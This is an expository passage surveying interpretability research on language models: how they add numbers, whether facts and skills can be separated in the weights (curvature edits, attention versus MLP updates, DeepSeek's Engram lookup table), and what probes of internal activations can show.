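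The researchers then suppressed features in the original model. Without the features for the final 6, it answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This suggests that the two paths are largely separate. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, and the same reasoning would predict a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, so the first result may be partly luck. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagram could reproduce, and their imitation of its MLP layers had an error of about 22%.

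Arora and colleagues used 10,000 sums and found the same types of feature in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The general finding therefore does not depend on Anthropic's imitation network or on one example.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That correctly describes the school method, but the researchers had traced a different one. The traced method provides another explanation for answers that are wrong by exactly ten. If the model's estimate of the sum is off by more than five, the nearest number with the right last digit will be ten too high or too low. A model can therefore seem to have forgotten to carry when its method has no carrying step.

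### How the accounts fit together

The narrow rules and the circles may be two descriptions of the same neurons. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%.

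Many of these neurons look like heuristics when examined individually. For example, one fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. But the 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. The neurons in a group push in different directions, and their combined push points to the answer's position on that circle. Switching off just the two neurons that deal with odd and even makes the model's answer less precise by shifting probability to neighbouring numbers.

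Llama also uses the same neurons to answer questions about the calendar. To work out "six months after August", it seems to add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle in which it represents the months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The model sometimes added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month. For "twenty months after October" and other questions it had got wrong, the copied activations produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

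This revises the idea of a bag of unrelated rules, because rules such as those for odd numbers and last digits are parts of one organised calculation. It also helps explain the missing multiplication step. Neurons in newer models multiply two matches, and on the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons used one match for each number. But on plain sums, all the neurons mixed the two numbers in both matches, so the exact calculation is still unclear. The 28 neurons also did worse by themselves when both numbers were large, which suggests that some neurons for estimating size are missing from the account.

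Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and another model with a similar representation may not add in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In models trained only on addition, the way the text is split into tokens determines whether the circles appear. When each number is a single token, the representation also varies with the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

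### What the training text contributes

If a model learned a method from certain documents, those documents should help it with many questions of the same kind. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern for mathematical questions. They estimated each document's influence, because retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too much computation. To check the estimates, they removed the highest-ranked documents from a small training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

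The study used 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a simple equation, and the models wrote out their working. Each factual question mostly drew on its own set of documents, while mathematical questions of the same type drew on overlapping sets in three of the four combinations of model and task. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. Computer code was heavily over-represented among the documents that most influenced the mathematical answers, whether that influence was positive or negative.

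The final answers rarely appeared in the most influential documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample, and the results of intermediate steps were usually absent from those documents too. This is evidence against the models having copied worked solutions, but weaker evidence against their having memorised the small sums within each solution. To answer (7 − 4) × 7, a model has to get from 3 × 7 to 21, and that fact probably appears in so many documents that removing any one of them would make almost no difference. The models could have memorised it without any single document having much influence. The study therefore supports the view that the models learned a procedure for setting out the steps, but it does not show how much they look up within each step.

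### Procedure, store or both

The language models add using both stored information and a procedure. The feature that produces a final 5 from numbers ending in 6 and 9 is stored information, like the single-digit sums that a child learns by heart. But it is used in 162 of the 8,100 two-digit sums, counting both orders, and in other tasks too. The Anthropic researchers found it active when Claude predicted the publication year of a journal volume. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires this kind of shared mechanism, which a table with a separate row for each sum would not provide.

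Damaging a language model's arithmetic also has an effect somewhere between deleting a row from the addition table and deleting the carrying step from the column program. Switching off one type of heuristic makes the model less accurate on a whole class of sums, but it still gets most of them right because its other heuristics favour the correct answer.

A procedure can be approximate and still give answers to new cases, though Nikankin and colleagues would resist calling this one an algorithm because it makes mistakes that a real algorithm would not. Its limited range is a more serious difference from column addition, which repeats the same step for every column, however many there are. These studies don't show a step that a model could repeat in this way, and the neurons and circles they describe handle numbers short enough to be single tokens.

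The method also helps explain why competence at addition comes in degrees. A model gives the right answer when the combined contributions of many neurons give it a higher score than any other answer, and the margin can be large or small. A model can therefore have every part of the method and still get some sums wrong, as Nikankin and colleagues found.

### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models usually work this way, running several mechanisms in parallel rather than relying on one. In their view, many of these mechanisms are simple and unreliable by themselves, and the output reflects their combined effect. They give factual recall as another example, since several components each make the right answer more likely for a different reason. They suggest that the transformer's design encourages this, because each layer has many attention heads and thousands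 of neurons that can all contribute.

A model can therefore contain a sound procedure that does not control its answer, so a wrong answer does not show that the procedure is missing. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on logical arguments in which a model had a circuit that correctly processed an argument's form, but other mechanisms that responded to its content often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one with the same form about apples being fruit.

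Beckmann and Queloz think that models have some forms of understanding, but that these differ greatly from human understanding, in which people value explaining many facts with few principles. Instead of asking whether models understand, they would investigate how their "strange minds" work. The evidence from addition is stronger for their claim that models use many mechanisms than for their claim that these mechanisms differ from one another. Feucht and colleagues found that a rule for last digits and a rule for even numbers, which look unrelated, can both come from the same operation on circles of different sizes. However, Anthropic's researchers found features that do not fit this pattern, such as one for numbers that begin with 9. People also combine methods, for example by estimating a total to check a written sum.

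It is hard to determine how many mechanisms a model uses without a complete account of the model, and at least one leading team has stopped aiming for one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work that it can test on today's models and connect to specific safety goals. Even for addition, Feucht and colleagues leave open how Llama gets from 14 to February. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some models, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, read every digit as a separate token and must need additional steps to combine them.

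## Whether knowledge and skill can be separated in the weights

In an ordinary language model, the mechanisms for recalling facts and for adding numbers overlap, and both rely heavily on MLP layers. This leaves open whether someone could remove a model's facts and keep its skills. Researchers have tried deleting selected parts of the weights, retraining one part at a time, and building models with a separate memory.

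### What a double dissociation can establish

Neuropsychologists have faced a similar problem with human memory. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, recall two classic findings. Some people with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text but don't remember the training sessions. Patients with a disorder of the neostriatum, a region deep in the brain, remember the training sessions but fail to learn a task that depends on habit. The first finding alone is weak evidence that skills and memories of events depend on different systems, because remembering events might simply be harder, so that almost any brain damage would affect it first. The second finding counts against that explanation, because if one ability were just more fragile than the other, it should have suffered in both groups.

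This is a double dissociation, in which each of two interventions harms one ability and spares the other. It is good evidence that the abilities depend on at least partly different things, but it doesn't show that they differ in kind. Deleting one row of an addition table loses 47 + 85 and spares 12 + 30, and deleting another row does the opposite. That is a perfect double dissociation between two sums, yet the table stores both in the same way. Abilities that fail separately may also share a good deal, as a car's radio and headlights share a battery. Damage can also block access to something without changing the place where it is stored.

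Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a double dissociation in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on factual questions and on reasoning questions, which included puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Disabling the parts associated with recall lowered accuracy by 15% on factual questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts associated with reasoning lowered it by 3% on factual questions and 14% on reasoning questions. Disabling the same number of random parts lowered both by about 2%. The separation is clear, but the tests used only 30 questions of each type, so the larger drops amount to four or five questions at most. Experiments with more tasks have given less clear results.

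### Removing the flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to remove memorised text from a model without first listing the text. Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. A direction in a trained model's weights is a particular combination of increases and decreases. It has high curvature if changing the weights slightly in that direction quickly makes the model's predictions worse, and it is flat if the predictions hardly change.

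Earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature, because a small change to the right weights can spoil an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large amount of text, so to remove memorised text they removed the flattest directions rather than the sharpest.

Averaging curvature over many texts can make a direction look flat even when it is sharp for one memorised text. In a set of 1,000 texts, a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average curvature of 1. A direction that matters only for reciting one text might have a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. For the memorised text, the second direction is a hundred times sharper than the first, but on average it is ten times flatter. Each memorised text has a different sharp direction, so none of them stands out in the average.

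To estimate the averages, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through Olmo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. At each weight matrix W in the MLP layers, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients, which measure how much a small change in the matrix's output would alter the loss. They then split the matrix into components:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼᵀ

average curvature of component *ij* ≈ λᵢμⱼ

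Here *q*ⱼ is a pattern in the incoming activations, and μⱼ measures its average strength. The output pattern is *p*ᵢ, and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to it on average. Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between the two patterns. A component therefore counts as flat if its input pattern is rare or weak, or if the loss is usually insensitive to its output pattern. In layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32, the researchers kept the most curved components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

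They tested the edited model on passages that the original could continue word for word almost every time. It could still do so for 3.4% of the web passages and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. Its predictions of ordinary text also got worse, by about a quarter of a bit per token. On other tasks, it kept very different shares of its original scores:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
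|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

A similar experiment on an image classifier gives the clearest evidence of separation. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could only memorise. Before the edit, the model gave 81.6% of these images their memorised label and 10.5% their true one. Afterwards, those figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The weights already held the ability to recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had overridden it.

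The language-model scores are a single dissociation, since no matching edit damaged logic and spared facts. Mathematics and factual recall might therefore just be more fragile than logic. The full results count against this, because a second edit, included for comparison, barely affected arithmetic while doing more damage elsewhere. This edit switched off individual weights chosen using examples of memorised text. It cut the score on a test of multi-step arithmetic only from 29.2% to 27.2%, but cut the score on a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible from 84.0% to 66.4%. The curvature edit cut the arithmetic score to 11.6% and left the sport score at 83.2%.

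The same comparison also gives something close to a double dissociation between arithmetic and sorting words into alphabetical order. The curvature edit left word sorting at 13.6%, while the comparison edit reduced it to 0.4%. Both tasks seem to need a procedure, so this division has little to do with facts and skills. (The second edit sometimes made the model produce nonsense, which may be all that went wrong with the sorting.)

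### Why arithmetic falls nearer to facts than to logic

In one of the mathematics questions, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and set out the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220.

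The edited model kept the plan for solving the problem and got two multiplications right, failing only at the last addition. This fits the possibility, left open by Ruis and colleagues, that a model looks up the small sums within each step. The sheep problem is only one example, and Merullo and colleagues say that not all the edited model's answers were so close to the original model's.

They offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for little else. Their method can't distinguish these, because it measures how much a component matters across ordinary text, most of which contains no sums. Even a general procedure for addition would rarely be used, so it would look flat. Neurons that respond to last digits or to a range of answers would look flat for the same reason. Logical words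 such as "not" and "if" are common in ordinary text, so the components that handle them are probably used far more.

Arithmetic also leaves less room for error. A total that is off by 40 gets no credit, whereas a model that can no longer follow a true-or-false question can still guess right half the time.

The edit's effect on facts also depended on how often they are used. Accuracy on some of the most common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest types, fell by 78%. The ranking by frequency is rough, because it comes from an earlier Olmo model with different training data. Still, an edit that separated facts from skills should have damaged both types of fact. This edit seems to have separated what the model uses often from what it uses rarely, and both groups include facts and skills.

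The edit changed the neurons' keys but not their values, so some of the memorised content may still be there with nothing to activate it. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed it, and they think memorised text would probably resurface after further training. They also left the attention layers untouched, which may help explain why the model could still answer questions from a supplied passage.

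### Training one part at a time

Peng and colleagues directly compared attention and MLP layers in a small transformer with 25 million weights. They divided the attention weights into query-key weights, which determine which earlier positions each position draws on, and value-output weights, which determine what information it takes from them.

The model first trained on two tasks at once. The first was to memorize 196,000 random sequences like those that Morris and colleagues used, which was more than it could hold. It stored about 3.6 bits per weight, as their models had. The second task was breadth-first search, a procedure that explores a network of linked points by visiting the nearest points first. Each question described a new network of 32 points, and the model had to list the links in the right order. It got the whole list right for 93% of networks it had never seen.

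The researchers then taught it depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. They updated only one group of weights at a time and measured how much of the memorised material survived:

| Weights updated | Accuracy on the new procedure | Stored memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key | about 91.2% | 54% |
| Value-output | about 91.2% | 19% |
| MLP | 90.5% | 28% |
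| MLP, equal number of weights | about 86% | 39% |

The gap in accuracy between the attention weights and the full MLP layers is only about 70 of the 10,000 test networks, so any of these groups could learn the procedure well. But the MLP layers have nearly four times as many weights as either attention group, and the gap grew to about five percentage points when training updated an equal number of weights in each. Attention weights seem better suited to this procedure, but this does not show that a model keeps its skills in its attention layers.

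The order was different for memorising new random sequences. The MLP weights stored 2.80 bits per weight, the value-output weights 2.30 and the query-key weights 1.54. Peng and colleagues call the two results together a double dissociation. The dissociation is in what each part learns best, which is weaker than showing that damage to one part destroys only one ability.

In fact, the damage often extended to a skill that was supposed to depend mainly on other weights. After learning the new sequences, the model could no longer complete a single breadth-first search, whichever weights the researchers had updated. When given the correct steps so far, it could still predict 49% of the next tokens if they had updated the MLP layers, 23% if they had updated the query-key weights, and almost none if they had updated the value-output weights.

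### Where a memory is and how the model reaches it

In the table, value-output weights hold less information than MLP weights, but changing the value-output weights destroyed more of the model's memory. Peng and colleagues suspected that these attention weights were helping the model retrieve memories stored elsewhere, and they devised a reset-and-recovery test to check.

Researchers trained a model only on random sequences and then reset one group of weights to random starting values. They retrained the whole model on 10% of the sequences and tested it on the other 90%. Random sequences contain no information about each other, so the model could recover the other 90% only if the information had survived in the weights they had not reset.

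With a small set of sequences, retraining on a few of them let the model recover 42% of the rest after a reset of the query-key weights, 35% after a reset of the value-output weights, and none after a reset of the MLP layers. Either attention group could have held the whole set, but the MLP layers apparently stored it. Retraining restored some of the access that the attention weights had provided, but it could not restore the content lost when the MLP layers were reset.

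The result is much weaker for fuller models. When the sequences took up 75% of the MLP layers' capacity, recovery after an attention reset fell to between 3% and 5%, and with the largest set it was about 1.8%. Peng and colleagues think that access to a larger memory is harder to restore. With the largest set, 0.26% of the material also survived an MLP reset, which suggests that the attention weights had begun to store some of the overflow.

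In a further experiment, mixing 1% of the old sequences into the training on depth-first search raised the share of the memory left intact from 19% to 76% when the value-output weights were updated, and from 28% to 56% when the MLP layers were updated. This supports the distinction, because the small amount of old data protected access to the memories better than it protected the memories themselves.

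This makes the comparison with a library catalogue somewhat more apt, because some of the attention weights seem to work a little like an index. It also means that finding which part a model needs for recall does not show where the model stores the memory. Resetting the value-output weights would have looked, on an ordinary test, like destroying the memory.

Peng and colleagues then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and found mostly larger differences. When they trained it to predict the output of computer programs, it scored about 29% if they updated either group of attention weights and 21% if they updated the MLP layers. After this training, it could still answer 67% of the factual questions it had known if they had updated the query-key weights, 33% for the value-output weights and 7% for the MLP layers. When they taught it new facts, it recalled 92% of them if they updated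 the MLP layers, 30% for the value-output weights and 1% for the query-key weights.

Here the MLP update destroyed more factual knowledge than the value-output update, the reverse of the result in the small model. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic training data contain enough facts to preserve the routes. This experiment also did not compare updates to equal numbers of weights. But in both models, updating the query-key weights was the best way to add a procedure without losing facts.

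### A model with its own lookup table

Developers could build a separate store into a model instead of looking for one in a finished model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* with Engram, a lookup table inside a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They argue that ordinary transformers waste computation on fixed phrases. In one earlier analysis, a model needed about six layers to get from the token "Wales" to the person "Diana, Princess of Wales".

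Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text at each position. A fixed formula converts each group into row numbers, and Engram reads lists of numbers from those rows of the table. The choice of rows depends only on the text, so the computer can fetch them before the model reaches the layer that needs them. There are far more possible phrases than rows, however, and unrelated phrases can share a row. The model therefore uses a gate to check each result against the context:

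α = σ(*h* · *k* / √*d*)

addition to the activations ≈ α*v*

Here *h* is the current list of activations, *d* is its length, and *k* and *v* come from the rows that Engram reads. The function σ turns the match between *h* and *k* into a number between 0 and 1. The model rescales *h* and *k* first, and a small extra layer adjusts the result. The gate tends to open at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

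To test whether a table was a better use of weights than more experts, Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each. Both were mixtures of experts, which split the MLP layers into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In one model, they replaced some of the experts with a table of 5.7 billion weights. The two models used the same amount of computation and the same training text. In smaller trials, models did best when the table had about 20% to 25% of the weights that the model leaves idle at each token. Giving it much more made predictions worse, because looking up stored information cannot replace computation.

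The table improved scores on reasoning more than on many tests of knowledge. Scores rose from 50.9% to 55.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 70.1% to 73.8% on a set of hard science questions. They rose less on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions (57.4% to 60.4%), and on two tests of plain factual recall, TriviaQA (48.8% to 50.7%) and PopQA (19.2% to 19.4%). However, the largest gain, 7.5 points, was on a test about classical Chinese poetry.

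Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the table assembling familiar phrases, which leaves the early layers free to do other work. They found that the activations in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those around layer 12 of the other model, as if the table had made the network deeper. The model's score for finding several pieces of information in a long text also rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

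### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues then switched off the table in the finished model without changing anything else. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

They also caution that the rest of the model trained with the table in place, so switching it off afterwards creates a situation that never occurred in training. Some of the damage may come from this mismatch, especially on tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrate on factual recall and reading comprehension, the two extremes.

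The Engram model scored 50.7% on TriviaQA. With its table switched off, it would keep 29% of that score, or about 15%. The comparison model, which never had a table, scored 48.8%, so a model of this size can store nearly as many of these facts without one. Switching off the table therefore shows how much this particular model came to depend on it, not how much the table adds.

The collapse may not show that the facts were stored in the table. Engram, starting at layer 2, does much of the early layers' work of combining words into names. Without it, the model might fail to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales" and so never retrieve facts about her that are still stored in later layers. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because the model can match a name in the question to the same name in the passage. The experiment by Peng and colleagues is a reason for caution here, since a model that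 can't retrieve its facts can look exactly like one whose stored facts have been damaged.

Later research also makes the table look less like a database. *TF-Engram* (July 2026), a paper on building such tables without training, points out that the original table learns along with the rest of the model and is not simply an external store. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a variant called Engram-Nine gave the most common phrases their own rows instead of having them share rows with other phrases, but this did not improve prediction at the same total size. Mixing up the entries for common phrases would be a serious fault in a database, but the rest of the model seems able to compensate for it.

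### When a separate memory helps

A separate memory should be easier to correct than facts spread through the weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a way to update a model by storing an extra list of numbers for each chosen phrase, while the original table stays fixed. The list takes effect whenever its phrase appears. Because each phrase has its own list, two edited phrases can't interfere by sharing a row. But a fact about Diana might come up in a sentence that contains none of the chosen phrases, and then the edit would have no effect.

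Adding memory can also hurt performance. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added Engram-style memory to two existing Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry. On questions that the models had answered inconsistently, switching the memory on raised biology scores by about 2 points but lowered chemistry scores by about 4. However, it raised scores by 4.7 points on one group of chemistry questions where the original reasoning had gone wrong.

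Bi and colleagues conclude that memory can supply a missing association but can also disrupt reasoning that was already sound. The best place to add it varied by task and model. In the older model, adding memory at late layers worked best for finding errors in laboratory instructions, and adding it at middle layers worked best for answering questions about them, but the model put the steps in order best with no memory at all. The newer model ordered steps better with memory. Many of these differences are only a few points, and a memory added to a finished model may behave differently from one present throughout training. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a store of facts can only help.

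Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *HRM-Text* by building a model with strong reasoning and relatively little factual training. The model has a billion weights and passes its activations through the same layers several times. They trained it on 40 billion unique tokens of instructions and responses, instead of trillions of tokens of general text. It scored 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Olmo 3 7B scored 40.0%. On MMLU, which needs broader knowledge, it scored 60.7% and Olmo scored 65.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that future systems could combine a small reasoning core like this one with a separate store of facts, and mention Engram as a step in that direction.

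The model is not a pure reasoning core, though, because its training data included rewritten Wikipedia articles, and scoring 60.7% on MMLU requires a fair amount of knowledge. The data also included large collections of mathematics problems. An ordinary transformer with the same size, training method and amount of computation reached 48.4% on MATH, so the unusual design explains only part of the result. The model's score of 82.2% on DROP, which requires reasoning about facts in a supplied passage, is more encouraging for the proposal. Wang and colleagues have not yet connected the model to a separate memory, which would test more directly whether its skills work as well with facts that it did not learn itself.

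## What probes of internal activity show

Researchers can also study a model without deleting or retraining its weights, by examining its activations while it works. If a network computes the carry in 47 + 85, something in its activations should differ between sums with a carry and sums without one. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to find such a difference.

### How a linear probe works

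The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of a carry = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run the network on many sums, record the activations, and label each sum by whether its units column produces a carry. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe gives the right labels high probabilities, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then score the probe on sums that were not used in training.

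Suppose two of the activations equal the units digits of the two numbers, so that *h* is (7, 5) for 47 + 85. A probe could learn weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −9.5. The total is 7 + 5 − 9.5 = 2.5, which gives a 92% probability of a carry. For 42 + 85, the total is −2.5 and the probability is 8%. If anything above 50% counts as a carry, this probe classifies every sum correctly.

But this network has only copied the digits. The probe itself adds them and compares the sum with 9.5, so its perfect score is no evidence that the network has worked out when to carry. A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network computed a property or the probe learned to compute it. The problem is worse for probes with hidden layers, which can learn more complicated calculations.

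### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "noun" and "verb". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag.

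selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe improved accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. The larger probe's slight advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence of anything in ELMo.

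Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher in the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks differ from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises each word's tag. High selectivity is therefore evidence against memorisation, but a probe that is bad at memorising words might still be good at working out grammar from context.

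Control tasks remain a standard check on probes, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Researchers now design them to rule out whatever shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a success above a failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting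 more than position.

### How much effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work as well as how accurate it becomes. They used the description length of the labels for someone who already has the activations. As in the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity, they counted the bits needed to encode each batch of labels just before the probe trained on it:

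description length = *t* log₂ *K* + Σ log₂(1 / probability the current probe gives to the next batch)

The first term is the code length for the first batch, which has *t* labels with *K* possible values each. The sum adds the code lengths for the later batches. If the activations make a property easy to find, the probe predicts well after a few examples, and the later batches have short codes. Code lengths stay high for much longer if the probe has to memorise a label for every word.

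In ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. Description length gave a more sensible ranking, as it was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302). In the next layer, the gap widened to 96 against 515. Voita and Titov repeated the input-layer test with ten probe designs. The real tags had the shorter description length in all ten, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight.

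They also replaced all of ELMo's weights above the input layer with random ones. A probe could still identify parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. Description length differed more, at 294 kilobits for the randomized model and 192 for the trained one.

### Why nearly everything is present

A network with random weights can do this well because it scrambles its input without losing the information in it. Hewitt and Liang had already noted that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models almost always preserve it, before and after training, in the sense that different prompts give different activations at the last token.

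The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them. It is not zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the activations identical, just as a random point on a ruler has no chance of falling exactly on the 5 cm mark. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into that small set.

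The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models. They found no pair with the same activations. They also developed a method to recover a prompt from its activations. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so the method tries possible tokens until one matches, then repeats this for each later position. Using one layer's activations at every position, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. They leave open how to do this efficiently from the last position alone.

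The activations at the end of "47 + 85 =" determine the answer, 132, even in a network that has random weights and cannot add. They also determine whether 47 is prime and anything else someone could work out from the prompt. Finding such information in a transformer's activations therefore shows almost nothing about what the model has learned.

The probes that found hidden factual knowledge are more informative than a probe for an arithmetic carry would be, because the facts were not in the prompt. For example, a question about where Oasis played its first gig doesn't contain the answer, so a probe that picks the right club without having been trained on that fact must be drawing on something in the model's weights.

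### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that, like epiplexity, depends on how much the reader can compute. By Shannon's measure, an encrypted message is as informative about the sender's plans as the original, but an eavesdropper who couldn't decrypt it would learn almost nothing from it.

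Let *V* be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. Then:

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the lowest average of log₂(1/probability given to *Y*) that any predictor in *V* can reach using *X*

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*)

H_V(*Y*) is the lowest expected loss, in bits, that a predictor in *V* can achieve on *Y* without *X*. Usable information is the number of bits by which access to *X* lowers that loss. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

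Suppose that half the sums in a test have a carry, so that predicting whether a sum has one without the activations gives a loss of 1 bit. In an early layer, the best linear probe gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, for a loss of 0.74 bits. In a later layer it gives 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. The usable information has grown from 0.26 to 0.85 bits, although Shannon's measure is 1 bit for both layers and for the prompt. Processing can never increase Shannon information about a property, but it can increase usable information by making the property easier to extract.

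Whether a network "has" the carry is thus a matter of degree. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a further version that counts only the information the activations add to some other variable. That version would give zero for the network that only copied the units digits, because a linear probe could do just as well with the digits themselves.

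The result still depends on the choice of *V*, and the definition does not determine which choice is right. Linear probes are a reasonable default, since attention and MLP layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations. However, an MLP layer can extract properties that a linear probe would miss. A model may also not use information that is easy to extract.

### Changing the board in an Othello model

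Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The best-known example of this used a model of the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

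Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares such as "E6", with no board and no rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. It could not have just memorised the games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

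They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The untrained network's activations presumably preserve the moves too, so this comparison suggests that the trained model, rather than the probe, did most of the computation needed to reconstruct the board.

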